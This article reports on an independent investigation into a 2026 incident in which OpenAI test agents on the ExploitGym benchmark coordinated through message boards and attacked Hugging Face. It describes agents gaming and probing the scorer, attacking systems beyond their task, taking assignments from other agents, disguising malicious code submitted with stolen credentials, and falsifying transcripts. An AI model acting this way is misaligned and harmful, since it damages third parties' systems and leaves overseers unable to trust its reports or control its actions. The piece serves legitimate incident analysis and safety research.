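The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn mainly by reading logs. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a way to exchange messages, and eventually attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release.

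Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

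The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This contradicted early reports that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. The investigators based their conclusion on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, which they had an AI model tag for motives.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
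|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are not decisive, because nearly all the agents showed both of the top two motives. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, in which the main motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the tags in detail.

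The circumstances support their reading. Within hours of first contact, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Learning about the scorer might have helped them pass such a check, while stealing answers would not have.

Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, which their actions alone could not have shown. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found no evidence of agents shaping their reasoning to fool the scorer, although they put great effort into making their actions look legitimate. That makes the reasoning more credible as evidence, but as the blackmail scenarios illustrate, a sentence stating a motive may still have had no effect.

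Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a hash-chained log would have protected the false entries along with the true ones.

### An AI model as the reader

Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

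Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

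Sol had also taken part in the attack, since about 5% of the agents were running on it. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. They saw no sign of this but weren't confident they would have detected it. A different company's model might have been a safer choice for the analysis, though it could have made many of the same mistakes.

Human judgement improved the record. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. When the investigators checked who had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of the authors in that set, so they had been working with a minority of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a broader set. The investigators tried to trace 100 random messages in it and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

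### The dispute over access

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers.

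OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the rest. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced how they handled drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

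Readers who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* (2026) were harsher about OpenAI than about the investigators. One complained that the team was far too small, the scope too narrow and the choice of reader unacceptable if models ever do cooperate against people. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the same people back, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, by law if necessary.

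Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate, and that the alternative was to rely on OpenAI's account alone. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that account ran to 37 pages and came out on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The defence is reasonable where the transcripts are concerned, but more visits would not have made up for the lack of access to the main model, because without it nobody could test what the transcripts seemed to show.

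### Which conclusions a rerun could test

Wijk and colleagues describe experiments that tested their data. They traced messages, hid some known times, and checked how well their method estimated those times. Their conclusions about why the agents acted, however, came from reading.

| Conclusion | Evidence | A rerun that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Classification of their recorded actions | None needed |
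| Most joined to learn about the scorer | Tags on their written reasoning | Tell agents exactly how the scorer works before they join |
| Impossible tasks led agents to cheat | Reading, and the benchmark's known faults | Give the same agents tasks that they can solve |
| Other agents' example weakened ethical doubts | Remarks such as "peers doing it" | Remove the other agents' messages |

These tests would not require repeating the whole attack. An experimenter could restore one agent's text to the moment before it joined the attack, change one message, and sample its next decision many times with no connection to the outside world. If agents that already understood the scorer joined just as often, curiosity about the scorer could not have been the main reason. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available for these tests, but its results might not apply to the main model.

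METR had asked for this kind of access before the investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

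The report shows why access to training matters. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the transcripts don't show whether that training was responsible, and the question was outside the agreed scope.
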